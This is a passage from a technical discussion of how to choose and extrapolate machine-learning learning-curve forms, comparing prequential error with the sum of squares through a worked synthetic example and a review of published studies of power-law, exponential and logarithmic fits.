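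One remedy is to start summing the prediction errors later. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, studied forecasts of a series from its own past values and found that results can vary dramatically with where the sum starts. With a suitably late start, the forecasts can be as good as possible for large samples in most practical situations.

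This follows from the c_t, which are roughly p/t in a well-behaved regression, so a sum that starts a fraction δ of the way through the data has a penalty of p·σ²·ln(1/δ). A later start also leaves fewer squared gaps with which to detect a wrong form. Dividing the penalty by the share of the data that remains, 1 − δ, gives 2.56p·σ² for a start a tenth of the way through, 1.39p·σ² for a start halfway, and close to p·σ² for a very late start, which is about the penalty in AIC. The choice of starting point therefore also sets the penalty. With seven anchors, starting at the sixth leaves two gaps, which is much like holding out the largest anchors.

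Määttä and Roos keep the early forecasts but reduce their influence. In place of the normal distribution they use Student's t-distribution, whose tails are much thicker when there are few data. The score for point t becomes

((t − m)/2)·ln(1 + gap²/(λ²(t − m − 1))),

starting from t = m + 2, so the very first forecast drops out. For a gap ten times as large as λ, the first score in the sum is ln(101), or 4.6, where the normal distribution would give 50. As t grows, the score approaches the normal one, and Määttä and Roos prove that for large samples the two methods choose the same model.

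They tested the method on simulated regressions with 100 to 200 observations and ten possible variables, generating 1,000 datasets per setting. Predictive least squares tends to favour simple models, so it did extremely well when the true model was a constant and clearly worst of all the criteria when the true model contained all ten variables. The Student-t version did better in the ten-variable case. Over all settings it was close to the best sequential method, though BIC was better still. The scale λ² had to be chosen in advance. A value of 100 worked well even though the noise variance was 4, but 0.01 did worse in the simpler settings, so it is safer to guess too high. With only seven anchors, erratic forecasts are a bigger problem than in these much larger samples, and the Student-t version's thicker tails should help more.

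### When no form is exactly right

Grünwald gives the extra log loss from estimating the parameters as (p/2)·ln k and notes that Rissanen and Dawid discovered this result independently in 1984. The proofs assume that the data come from a member of the fitted family. A learning-curve form is only an approximation, so this assumption is nearly always false.

In this case, according to Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij's *Following the Flattened Leader*, the penalty for a common class of one-parameter models is ½·ln k times the ratio of the data's true variance to the variance under the best model in the family. Suppose a forecaster treats the number of mistakes as binomial, but the random choice of training examples makes the real variance four times as large. The penalty per parameter is then about 2·ln k instead of ½·ln k, and the score favours simple forms far more than BIC would. No method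 that forecasts with a single member of the family avoids this problem, whichever estimate of the parameter it uses.

They make each forecast slightly wider than the fitted model's to allow for uncertainty in its parameters. They call this flattening and prove that it restores the penalty of (p/2)·ln k for outcomes within a bounded range, whether or not the model is true. In model-selection experiments, the flattened forecasts performed acceptably, unlike the ordinary ones.

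The same idea suits learning curves. A normal forecast at anchor t should have variance σ²(1 + c_t), where σ² is estimated from the spread between repeated training runs. The expected log-score penalty for each forecast is then ½·ln(1 + c_t), compared with ½·c_t at a fixed variance. In the seven-anchor example, this reduces POW3's extra penalty over ILOG2 from 6.3 to 1.5. BIC's penalty for one parameter is 0.97 on the same scale, so the wider forecasts bring the comparison much closer to the theory without discarding any anchors.

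### Forms that become better late

The prequential error sums error over all the anchors, but the forecaster needs the form that works best at the largest sizes. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, illustrate the problem with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One model predicts each character from the character before it, and the other from the previous two. The second model has 84 times as many parameters, so it learns more slowly. After 26,000 characters, it is about 7,200 bits behind on accumulated log score. From then on it predicts better, but its total does not catch up until about 58,000 characters, so choosing by the total between those two points selects the worse model.

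The delay also occurs with small models. Suppose normally distributed data have a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.1. Assuming a mean of zero gives better predictions up to 100 observations, and estimating the mean gives better ones after that. By van Erven and colleagues' approximation, estimating the mean does not have the better accumulated score until about 650 observations.

With learning curves, an early lead for ILOG2 can hide that POW3 has predicted the last few anchors better. Van Erven and colleagues' switch distribution allows the model to change partway through the data, but it needs many observations to detect the change. With a dozen anchors or fewer, one can instead plot the running difference between two forms' totals. The line's final height shows which form wins overall, and its slope at the right-hand end shows which is forecasting better now. If the two disagree,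 the later anchors deserve more weight, although with only two or three of them the slope may reflect noise.

### Forecasting more than one step ahead

Like held-out anchors, one-step forecasts test only a short extrapolation, a factor of 2 if the anchors double. Two forms can be almost equally accurate one doubling ahead and still give different predictions six or seven doublings ahead. The ILOG2 and POW3 curves that matched each other between 1,000 and 10,000 examples differ by about 0.03 points at 20,000, which no realistic amount of testing would detect, and by 0.3 points at a million.

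The obvious change is to test longer steps. The forecaster fits the form to the first j anchors as before, but compares the forecast with the measured error h anchors further on. Seven doubling anchors and a smallest fit of three allow the following tests:

| Steps ahead | Extrapolation factor | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |

Testing a factor of 100 with even one forecast would require anchors up to 400 times the smallest size, for example from 1,000 to 400,000. Such a test would also measure extrapolation from small sizes, where the form may fit better or worse than at large ones. Several forecasts also have the same few large anchors as targets, so a single unlucky measurement at the largest size affects every row of the table.

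Forecasting several steps ahead matters even more when the anchors are close together. In LCDB 1.1, a one-step forecast is hardly an extrapolation because doubling the training-set size takes eight steps. A sensible rule is to choose the largest extrapolation factor the anchors allow, then set the number of steps to match.

### A learner's own test-then-train error

Machine-learning researchers also use "prequential" for a different quantity, which this section calls test-then-train error. It measures the learner's own predictions on single training examples and involves no curve form. The learner predicts the label of each new example, the researcher records the loss, and the learner then trains on that example.

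Prequential evaluation produces a rough learning curve in one pass through the data. A learner trained on i examples has expected loss e(i) on the next one, which is the height of its learning curve at i. Its expected total loss after N examples is the area under that curve, e(0) + e(1) + … + e(N − 1).

This curve can't directly replace measurements at anchors, for two reasons. First, a neural network that sees each example once has usually learned less from i examples than one trained on them until its loss stops improving, so its errors are higher. Second, many people report the running average of the errors, which lags behind the current error. If the excess error falls as n^(−α) with α below 1, its running average has the same exponent but is 1/(1 − α) times as high, or twice as high at α = 0.5. Averaging over only the most recent examples removes most of the lag.

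### Code length

When the loss is the log score, the test-then-train total also measures how far the learner can compress the labels. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of an untrained model and the same inputs. Only Alice has the labels:

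1. Alice uses the model's prediction for the first input to encode the first label, and sends the code to Bob.
2. Bob decodes the label with the same prediction.
3. Both train their copies on that example in exactly the same way, and move on to the next.

At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent its parameters. The total number of bits she sent is the accumulated log score. Choosing the model with the smallest total is a version of the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that compresses the data most.

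Retraining a large network after every example takes too much computation. *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual shortcut, which is to retrain from scratch at a series of sizes and use each model to predict all the examples up to the next size. The sizes typically grow exponentially, so log losses already measured at geometric anchors are enough to apply the method. The resulting code length is too high because the curve falls between anchors. With doubling anchors, the part above the asymptotic loss is overestimated by 21% if α = 0.5 and by 4% if α = 0.1. Bornschein and colleagues found that continuous training with repeated practice on earlier examples generally gave shorter codes for the same computation.

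*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still uses prequential code lengths to examine what language models have learned. It cites Blier and Ollivier's 2018 finding that these code lengths give much tighter estimates than the main alternative, which encodes an approximate distribution over the parameters.

The total loss favours learners that predict well from little data, which may not be what a forecaster wants. Bornschein and colleagues built images from three handwritten digits, one each in red, green and blue, and used the red digit as the label. They trained one network on the red channel alone and others on the red channel plus one or both of the irrelevant channels. With enough of the 100,000 examples, all of them predicted almost equally well. But the networks with irrelevant channels built up hundreds of units of extra loss in roughly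 the first 2,000 examples, so the total strongly favoured the red-only network. That is good evidence that only the red channel matters, but it does not help predict which network will have the lowest error at a million examples.

### Excess description length

Part of the total code length is unavoidable, since even a perfect model cannot predict noisy labels. Whitney and colleagues defined surplus description length as the total minus N times the lowest loss that the model class can reach. On a learning curve, this is the summed error above the asymptote. Computing it requires knowing the asymptote, which is the hardest thing for a forecaster to estimate.

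Donoway and colleagues replace the asymptote with the test loss of the final trained model. Their excess description length is

(total test-then-train loss) − N × (final test loss).

Every part of this quantity can be measured. They use it to study whether further training has taught a language model something new or only brought out an ability it already had. Bringing out an existing ability should take few examples and little information. The quantity is never larger than the surplus description length. On average it is not negative as long as training does not make the model worse on new data, but it can fall below zero if training continues into overfitting.

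The gap between surplus description length and excess description length depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the excess error is a·n^(−α) with α below 1, and the final model is the one trained on all N examples. The surplus description length is the summed excess above the asymptote, about a·N^(1−α)/(1 − α). Subtracting N times the final excess, which is a·N^(1−α), gives the excess description length, and this equals α times the original sum. With α = 0.1, the excess description length is therefore only a tenth of the surplus description length, and it omits most of what the learner has yet to learn. Under ILOG2 the share is roughly 1/ln(N), or about 8% at a million examples, and it keeps shrinking as N grows. Under EXP3 the two measures become equal once the curve has levelled off. A small excess description length can therefore mean that the learner had little to learn, or that it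 is learning very slowly.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, instead subtract the final model's loss on its own training examples from the test-then-train total. They call the result prequential regret, and computing it requires no test set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images, its correlation with the generalization error was above 0.9. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the subtracted loss is close to zero, so the regret nearly equals the total.

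### The total excess under each form

The three main forms give very different totals. Adding up the excess error over N examples gives approximately:

- EXP3: a/b, however large N becomes.
- POW3: a·N^(1−α)/(1 − α) for α below 1, and a·ln(N) for α = 1. For α above 1 the total is bounded.
- ILOG2: a·N/ln(N), which grows almost in proportion to N.

For the classifier with 15% error at 1,000 examples and an asymptote of 5%, the table shows how many more mistakes a test-then-train learner would make after the first 1,000 examples than a learner already at the asymptote:

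| Form | By 10,000 examples | By 100,000 | By 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, b = 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| POW3, α = 0.5 | 430 | 1,800 | 6,100 |
| POW3, α = 0.1 | 770 | 6,900 | 55,600 |
| ILOG2 | 740 | 6,500 | 54,200 |

A learner at its asymptotic error rate makes about 50,000 mistakes in a million examples. Under ILOG2, slow learning adds more than another 50,000. ILOG2 and the power law with α = 0.1 stay within 6% of each other throughout, so the total number of mistakes is no better than the curve itself at separating them.

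When α = 1, this area is related to the penalty for each parameter in a model. Amari and Murata showed that a model with d parameters fitted by maximum likelihood has an excess log loss of d/(2n). Summed over N examples, this is about (d/2)·ln(N), the penalty that Rissanen and Dawid found for the log score.

Whether the total is bounded also matters for theories that give each predictor a fixed description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate that length from the area between the learning curve and the loss at which it levels off. In their theory, a learner trades this length off against its loss on N examples, so it uses a simple feature when N is small and changes to a more complex but more accurate one when the reduction in loss outweighs the extra length. In their tests on images where digit shape, colour and a small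 watermark all helped to predict the label, networks changed features in the predicted order. But the area is finite only if the excess error shrinks fast enough, as it does under EXP3 or under POW3 with α above 1. With the exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured, or under ILOG2, the area keeps growing with N, so the estimated description length depends on where the measurement stopped.

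## One set of measurements scored both ways

We know a made-up classifier's true error at every training-set size, so we can use one to compare the sum of squares with the prequential error. Suppose its error, in percent, is exactly 10 + 100/√n, which is POW3 with an asymptote of 10, a scale of 100 and an exponent of 0.5. A forecaster who does not know this measures the error at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 examples and fits ILOG2 and EXP3. For now the measurements have no noise, so any gap between a fitted curve and the measurements comes from the curve's functional form.

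### The sum of squares on all five anchors

Least squares gives these curves:

- ILOG2: c = −0.23, a = 92.4, with an SSE of 0.13
- EXP3: c = 12.78, a = 10.54, b = 0.0041, with an SSE of 0.42

| Examples | Measured error | Gap from ILOG2 | Gap from EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.00 | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| 200 | 17.07 | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| 400 | 15.00 | −0.19 | +0.14 |
| 800 | 13.54 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
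| 1,600 | 12.50 | +0.21 | −0.30 |

The gaps are measured error minus fitted error. ILOG2 is within about 0.2 points of every measurement, and its SSE is less than a third of EXP3's even though it has one fewer parameter.

Its asymptote, however, is an error rate below zero. Researchers commonly interpret c as the limit of a learner's performance, as in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025), which fits both EXP3 and ILOG2, but here that would mean an accuracy above 100%. Forcing c to be zero raises the SSE only from 0.129 to 0.136, so a good fit is no evidence that the asymptote is right. Plotted against 1/ln(n), ILOG2 is a straight line, while the true error is a curve that flattens out at 10 as n grows. The line stays close to the curve over the five anchors, then keeps falling.

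EXP3's asymptote is also impossible, though less obviously, because at 12.78 it is higher than the 12.50 already measured at 1,600 examples. The fitted curve has almost stopped falling by that size, while the true error still has 2.5 points left to fall.

### The prequential error on the last two

EXP3 has three parameters, so the first fit of each form uses the first three anchors and forecasts the error at 800 examples. The second fit uses four anchors and forecasts the error at 1,600.

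| Anchors in the fit | Forecast for | Measured error | ILOG2 forecast | Miss | EXP3 forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 400 | 800 | 13.54 | 13.24 | +0.30 | 14.42 | −0.88 |
| 100 to 800 | 1,600 | 12.50 | 12.07 | +0.43 | 13.47 | −0.97 |

The squared prediction errors add up to 0.27 for ILOG2 and 1.73 for EXP3, so ILOG2 also has the lower prequential error, by a factor of more than six.

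The two scores would have disagreed if the forecaster had stopped at 400 examples. With three anchors, EXP3 passes through every point and has an SSE of zero, while ILOG2 has an SSE of 0.007. EXP3 has the better SSE, but its forecast error at 800 examples is almost three times that of ILOG2. Its asymptote is 14.39, and the next measurement is 0.85 points below that.

For ILOG2 the two scores are more closely related than they look. Dufour (1982), in *Recursive Stability Analysis of Linear Regression Relationships*, describes how econometricians check a regression with the same one-step forecasts. They divide each miss by √(1 + c_t), where c_t is again the extra variance from estimating the parameters, and call the result a recursive residual. When a new point joins the fit, the SSE grows by exactly the square of its recursive residual. This holds for any form that is linear in its parameters,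 as ILOG2 is. Since ILOG2 needs only two anchors to start, it has three forecasts to check:

| Forecast for | Miss | Divided by | Recursive residual | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.18 | 2.17 | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| 800 | +0.30 | 1.64 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| 1,600 | +0.43 | 1.43 | 0.298 | 0.089 |

The last column adds up to 0.129, the SSE of the five-anchor fit. The SSE therefore contains the same forecast errors as the prequential error, but scales them down, the early ones most. Squaring also removes their signs, which matter a good deal.

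### Extrapolating to 102,400 examples

At 102,400 examples, an extrapolation factor of 64, the true error is 10 + 100/320, or 10.31. ILOG2 forecasts 7.8 and EXP3 forecasts 12.8, so each is wrong by about 2.5 points, in opposite directions. ILOG2 did much better on both scores, but at this distance its forecast is no more accurate than EXP3's.

This learner needs 10,000 examples to reach 11% error. The ILOG2 curve predicts that about 3,700 would be enough, but the error at that size would actually be 11.6%. The EXP3 curve predicts that no amount of data would be enough.

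This is because both scores use training-set sizes where the forms differ little. Between 100 and 1,600 examples, the fitted curves are never more than about 0.5 points apart. At 102,400 examples they are 5 points apart, and nearly all of that gap develops beyond the last anchor.

### The signs of the misses

Both of ILOG2's misses in the prequential table are positive, meaning the measured error was higher than the forecast, and both of EXP3's are negative. ILOG2 was too optimistic at every step and EXP3 too pessimistic, and each erred in the same direction again at 102,400 examples. A form with the right shape would miss in either direction at random.

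Dufour recommends looking for exactly this, a systematic tendency to over-predict or under-predict, and also for trends in the parameters as the sample grows. In the example the trends are plain. The table shows what each form would have forecast for 102,400 examples as the anchors came in:

| Largest anchor in the fit | ILOG2 asymptote | ILOG2 forecast | EXP3 asymptote and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
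| 400 | −1.68 | 6.96 | 14.39 |
| 800 | −0.95 | 7.38 | 13.47 |
| 1,600 | −0.23 | 7.78 | 12.78 |

EXP3's excess error vanishes long before 102,400 examples, so its forecast equals its asymptote. Each new anchor raises the ILOG2 forecast by about 0.4 points and lowers the EXP3 forecast by 0.7 to 0.9. If either form were right, its forecast would not change, because fitting noiseless data from a curve of that form always recovers the same parameters. The changes from row to row, which the bottom row alone would not reveal, show that neither forecast has settled and that the true value probably lies above ILOG2's forecast and below EXP3's.

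The pattern is larger in forecasts over longer steps. Dufour notes that misses several steps ahead often show wider, more recognizable movements than one-step misses, but are harder to test formally because they are not independent. When fitted to the first three anchors and tested at 1,600 examples, ILOG2 misses by +0.66 and EXP3 by −1.89.

With only a few anchors, a formal test has little power. If the form is right and the noise is normal, recursive residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Two residuals share a sign half the time, and the chance that all of them do falls below 5% only with six or more. The Harvey–Collier test also uses their sizes. R Documentation's *Harvey-Collier Test* describes it as a t-test on the recursive residuals, whose mean should differ from zero if the true relationship bends where the model is straight, as it does with ILOG2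 here. But the three recursive residuals of 0.083, 0.183 and 0.298 give a t-statistic of 3.0, which would have to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level with two degrees of freedom.

Noise weakens the warning further. If each anchor had independent noise with a standard error of 0.33 points, as it would with 10,000 test examples, chance alone would typically produce misses of about 0.5 points in both of ILOG2's forecasts. That is more than the +0.30 and +0.43 caused by its wrong shape. EXP3's misses would stand out better, and its second, −0.97, is almost twice the typical miss from chance. Using the same test set for every anchor would remove much of this noise from the misses.

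Even a weak signal of this kind is useful when two forms err in opposite directions, because the true value then lies between their forecasts. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, looked for such ranges when estimating how many training images a vision model needs to reach a target score. Each formula they fitted was almost always either optimistic or pessimistic. For image classification, the lowest and highest estimates from eight formulas enclosed the true requirement more than 80% of the time. But the ranges could be very wide, running from about half the true requirement to about 30 times it for 3D object detection.

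In the invented example, the bracket is 7.8 to 12.8. Its midpoint, 10.3, matches the true error only by luck. At a million examples the midpoint is 9.6 and the true error is 10.1, and at 6,400 examples the midpoint is 11.5 and the true error is 11.25.

### Fitting the true form

Perhaps the forecaster should simply have used POW3. Without noise, any three anchors would recover the true curve. The calculation is short when the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 100, 400 and 1,600. Call the errors there y1, y2 and y3. Under POW3, each fourfold increase in data multiplies the excess error by the same factor, so

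(y2 − c)/(y1 − c) = (y3 − c)/(y2 − c).

Cross-multiplying and cancelling c² gives

c = (y1·y3 − y2²) / (y1 + y3 − 2·y2).

With errors of 20, 15 and 12.5, this is 25/2.5, or 10, which is exactly right. Alexander Aitken published the same formula in 1926 for estimating the limit of a slowly converging sequence from three successive terms.

The denominator is where the trouble lies. It is the difference between the two drops in error, 5 points and 2.5 points, and any noise in the measurements changes it. If the second drop were as large as the first, the denominator would be zero and the curve would have no asymptote at all. Suppose that the measured error at 1,600 examples is wrong by 0.3 points, about one standard error with 10,000 test examples, and that the other two measurements are perfect:

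| Measured error at 1,600 | Fitted asymptote | Fitted exponent | Forecast for 102,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 8.6 | 0.42 | 9.3 |
| 12.5 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.3 |
| 12.8 | 11.1 | 0.59 | 11.2 |

An error of 0.3 points in one measurement shifts the forecast by about 1 point and the asymptote by up to 1.4 points. An error at 400 examples has an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. If all three anchors have independent noise of 0.33 points, the standard error is about 1.9 points for the asymptote and 1.5 for the forecast. Fitting all five anchors reduces these to about 1.6 and 1.2.

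The test noise can also be larger than the usual formula gives when test questions come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds that accounting for the groups can more than triple the standard error. In this example, a measurement error of 1 point at 1,600 examples would put the asymptote anywhere from 3.3 to 12.9, a range almost as wide as the gap between ILOG2 and EXP3.

Experiments with real networks show the same instability. Hoiem and colleagues took the average and spread of an image classifier's error at four training-set sizes from 50 to 400, simulated 100 sets of measurements from them, and fitted a curve to each set. POW3 extrapolated to 1,600 better than the other forms they tried, but its asymptote varied widely between sets. The ambiguity can be far greater at long range. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) reports two power-law fits to the same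 synthetic data that were almost equally good but implied a 75-fold difference in the computation needed to reach a given loss.

Hoiem and colleagues therefore recommend summarizing a curve by two steadier numbers. One is the fitted error e at the largest size N. The other, which they call data-reliance, is β = 2α·(e − c), and it measures how steeply the error is still falling there. For d times as much data they forecast

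e + (1/√d − 1)·β.

In the invented example, e is 12.5 and β is 2.5, and the forecast for 64 times as much data is again 10.31. When the last measurement moves by 0.3 points either way, this forecast ranges from 9.6 to 11.0, a slightly narrower range than the 9.3 to 11.2 from the full POW3 curve. The range is narrower because of the assumption that excess error falls as 1/√n beyond N, which many generalization theories predict and which is true in this example. For a learner with a smaller exponent, the formula levels off too soon, so its long-range forecasts are too pessimistic.

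Noise also makes it hard for a forecaster to choose POW3 in the first place. POW3 generated the data, so its prequential error is zero without noise. With independent noise of variance σ² at every anchor, its expected prequential error over the two forecasts is about 15.5σ², compared with 0.27 + 4.7σ² for ILOG2. When σ is 0.33 points, these come to 1.7 and 0.8, so selecting by prequential error would on average favor ILOG2. It would take roughly 44,000 test examples per anchor to make the two expected errors equal.

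POW3 would usually rank first by sum of squares, with an expected value of 0.22 against 0.46 for ILOG2. This is weak evidence for POW3, since it would usually rank first even if ILOG2 were true.

The prequential choice, ILOG2, is also the wrong one for the forecast that matters, the error at 102,400 examples. Fitted to all five anchors, ILOG2's forecast there is too low by 2.5 points on average, with a standard error of only about 0.5. POW3's forecast has a standard error of about 1.2 points and almost no bias. The prequential test extrapolates by a factor of 2, where ILOG2's bias is a few tenths of a point and POW3's sensitivity to noise matters more. At a factor of 64, the bias is the larger problem. By the same small-noise approximation, if each anchor has fewer than about 2,000 test examples, POW3's forecasts vary so much that ILOG2 is closer on average, despite having the wrong shape.

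## What comparisons of the forms have found

Researchers have compared curve forms on real learners since the 1990s, and the power law, the exponential and the logarithm have each ranked first in some comparisons. Two design choices explain much of the disagreement. Some researchers scored each form on the training-set sizes used to fit it, while others scored its forecasts for larger sizes. Several early comparisons also used an exponential with no asymptote, which was unlikely to do well.

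### Scores on the measured points

Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on training sets of different sizes. They fitted a power law so that a user could predict the error at a larger size and decide whether more data would be worth its cost. According to Viering and Loog, the power law fitted best on 12 of the 14 datasets in that study. Last (2007) also found it best for decision trees. Singh (2005) tried four learners on four datasets and found that the logarithm fitted best.

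All three studies compared the same four forms: a straight line in n, LOG2, EXP2 and POW2. Leaving out the asymptote worsens the exponential's fit far more than the power law's. Viering and Loog think these researchers fitted EXP2 and POW2 by linear regression on the logarithm of the error. Fitting the invented classifier's error, 10 + 100/√n percent, in this way at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 examples gives a sum of squares on the original scale of 0.63 for POW2 and 8.8 for EXP2. With an asymptote, the exponential had a sum of squares of only 0.42. EXP2 must lose the same percentage of its error with every added example, so it cannot fall steeply and then flatten, while POW2 with a small exponent can approximate that shape quite well. POW2's better fits in these studies are therefore mainly evidence that learning curves flatten.

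Singh had doubts about the logarithm's better result because the fit concentrated on the first part of the curve, which may have made the power law look worse. Singh also did not test POW3. The logarithm described decision trees best, while neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible margin) more often followed a power law. Singh's result for decision trees contradicts Frey and Fisher's less than it seems to, because POW2 with a small exponent is almost a straight line when plotted against ln(n).

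Viering and Loog also describe an older experiment with neural networks on four synthetic problems, each of which the network could solve perfectly. The learning curves were exponential for the two problems with binary inputs, and a power law fitted best for the two with real-valued inputs. Whether a problem needed a hidden layer did not affect the form of the curve. The theory of Bousquet and colleagues would suggest roughly this pattern, because binary inputs allow only finitely many distinct classifiers, while real-valued inputs require cut-offs. The experimenters scored the fits by r² and noted that the better form was not always clear.

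In 2014 a group led by Boštjan Brumen ran C4.5 on 121 datasets and fitted four forms to the results: an exponential with an asymptote (EXP3), a power law with an asymptote (POW3), LOG2 and a straight line. They compared the fits by mean squared error on the measured points. At least one form fitted well on 86 of the datasets, and of these, EXP3 had the lowest error on 64 and POW3 on 13. EXP3 and POW3 have three parameters each, so neither had the advantage of an extra parameter. Viering and Loog count this study and the one with synthetic problems as strong evidence against the power law in certain settings.

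### The same group's opposite result in 2021

Seven years later, Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021) reported the opposite in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*. They used 130 datasets and trained decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. They left out the straight line and compared POW3, EXP3 and LOG2. POW3 fitted the measured points best, followed by EXP3 and then LOG2.

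The Wilcoxon signed-rank tests that Brumen and colleagues ran allow a rough estimate of the margins. The test ranks the curves by the size of the difference between two forms, then adds up the ranks of the curves on which each form fits better. With 352 curves, the test statistic reaches its maximum of about 16.3 when one form is better on every curve. For POW3 against LOG2 it was 16.28, so POW3 had the lower squared error on practically every curve, as expected because POW3 includes LOG2 as a limiting case. For POW3 against EXP3 it was 4.90, which means that POW3 had about 65% of the total ranks and EXP3 about 35%. When Brumen and colleagues fitted only the first quarter of each curve, the difference between POW3 and EXP3 was not significant.

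The 2021 paper lists what the group had changed since 2014 but does not explain why the result reversed. The change in learners could be the reason, since the 2014 study used only C4.5 and the 2021 study used four. But Brumen and colleagues pooled all four in their tests, so the published results do not show whether the exponential still fit decision trees best.

Another possible explanation is the choice of anchors. In 2014 the training set grew by 10 examples at a time. In 2021 it started at 50 and grew by 25, because smaller steps had produced too many irregular curves. With only a dozen or so examples, a classifier does little better than guessing, so its error curve also levels off at the left. EXP3 can fit this because it is finite at n = 0, but POW3 rises without limit as n approaches 0. Dropping the smallest anchors removes the part of the curve where POW3 is least realistic, and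 this alone might have changed which form fitted some datasets better.

The measurements were also noisy. Brumen and colleagues tested each model on a single held-out fifth of the data. A dataset of 500 cases therefore gives 100 test cases, and an error of 20% measured on them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. EXP3 and POW3 often differ by only a few tenths of a point within the measured range, so noise must have determined which form fit better in many of the individual comparisons.

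In studies of human practice, averaging curves had favoured the power law. Averaging cannot explain why the power law fitted best here, because Brumen and colleagues fitted each dataset's curve separately. They note the contrast with human learners and leave it for further research.

### Early tests on unseen sizes

The 2021 study by Brumen and colleagues also tested forecasts by fitting each form to the first quarter, half or three quarters of a curve and calculating its squared error over the whole curve. By the same rank calculation, about 56% of the ranks favored POW3 over EXP3 after a quarter of the curve, 63% after half and 61% after three quarters. The difference after a quarter was not significant. These scores measure fit as well as forecasting, because the whole curve includes the points used in the fit, which made up three quarters of the scored points in the last case.

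Gu, Hu and Liu (2001) extended Frey and Fisher's work to larger datasets and to logistic regression, a linear classifier. They found that POW3 extrapolated best overall, ahead of forms with four parameters. Kolachina and colleagues (2012) ran the only early study to include ILOG2, and they also preferred a power law for their 96 machine-translation curves. Hoiem and colleagues later preferred POW3 for image classifiers.

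The published comparisons are easier to reconcile when one looks at which forms took part:

| Study | Exponential forms | Power laws | Others | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Fisher, 1999 | EXP2 | POW2 | straight line, LOG2 | POW2 |
| Gu, Hu and Liu, 2001 | WBL4 | POW2, POW3 | LOG2, VAP3, MMF4 | POW3 |
| Singh, 2005 | EXP2 | POW2 | straight line, LOG2 | LOG2 |
| Last, 2007 | EXP2 | POW2 | straight line, LOG2 | POW2 |
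| Kolachina and colleagues, 2012 | EXP3, EXP4, EXPP3 | POW3, POW4 | ILOG2 | POW3 |
| Brumen's group, 2014 | EXP3 | POW3 | straight line, LOG2 | EXP3 |
| Brumen and colleagues, 2021 | EXP3 | POW3 | LOG2 | POW3 |

VAP3 is a power law multiplied by exp(b/n), and EXPP3 is another variant of the stretched exponential. Only the last three studies compared EXP3 directly with POW3. The power law did better in two of them, and the exponential did better in the third, which evaluated the curves only on the points used to fit them.

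### Kadie's near-ties

Kadie grouped curve forms by "order", meaning whether the error depends on the number of examples, n, exponentially, as 1/n, as a power of n, or through the logit, the transformation behind the logistic curve. Kadie concluded that forms of the same order fit about equally well and differ in the details of their constraints and parameters.

The evidence came from 99 sets of learning-curve data, all produced with C4.5 on the soybean, heart and hearing cases. Nine of these tested how well each form described a curve built from all the cases. In the other 90, Kadie fitted the forms to a curve built from 100 cases and forecast the accuracy with nearly all of them. The forecast scores, on the scale where 1 is perfect, were:

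| Curve | Soybean | Heart | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola adjusted for uneven class sizes | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.925 |
| Curve derived from worst-case learning theory | 0.980 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Plain hyperbola | 0.987 | 0.866 | 0.926 |
| Logistic curve | 0.230 | 0.501 | 0.454 |

Kadie's fifth candidate, the adjusted hyperbola, changed only the noise model. In paired tests over the 30 draws, it forecast better than the theoretical curve on the heart data, worse on the hearing data and no differently on the soybean data. It forecast better than the plain hyperbola only on the heart data, where the plain version's estimate of the asymptote was far off in a few draws.

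The ties are less surprising given that the excess error in all three good curves shrinks roughly as 1/n at large n. The logistic curve has no adjustable asymptote and approaches an error of zero exponentially, so it has the same weakness as EXP2. Kadie's experiments therefore show that the fine details of a form matter little when its rate of decay and asymptote are right, but they do not show whether an exponential or a power law fits better, because EXP3 was not a candidate.

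### The large database and its four-parameter forms

LCDB 1.0, by Mohr and colleagues, made much larger tests possible, with curves for 20 learners and about 246 datasets. In Viering and Loog's summary of the findings, power laws often fitted well but not necessarily better than some other forms. The four-parameter forms (POW4, EXP4, WBL4 and MMF4) often did about equally well on the larger datasets, and MMF4 and WBL4 did better than the other two when enough of the curve was available for fitting. This reversed the result of Gu, Hu and Liu, who had found POW3 better than MMF4 and WBL4 on far fewer curves.

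The WBL4 and EXP4 formulas describe the same curves, so WBL4's lead can only come from the fitting. Differences between forms that describe different curves may also come from the fitting.

Two student theses at Delft University of Technology support this suspicion. *A Comparative Analysis of Learning Curve Models and their Applicability* (Kalandadze, 2023) compared POW4, EXP4 and MMF4 using the fits stored in LCDB. MMF4 and EXP4 had lower median errors than POW4 for all 20 learners. Both were also better than POW4 on datasets with few classes, and MMF4 was better for most numbers of input features.

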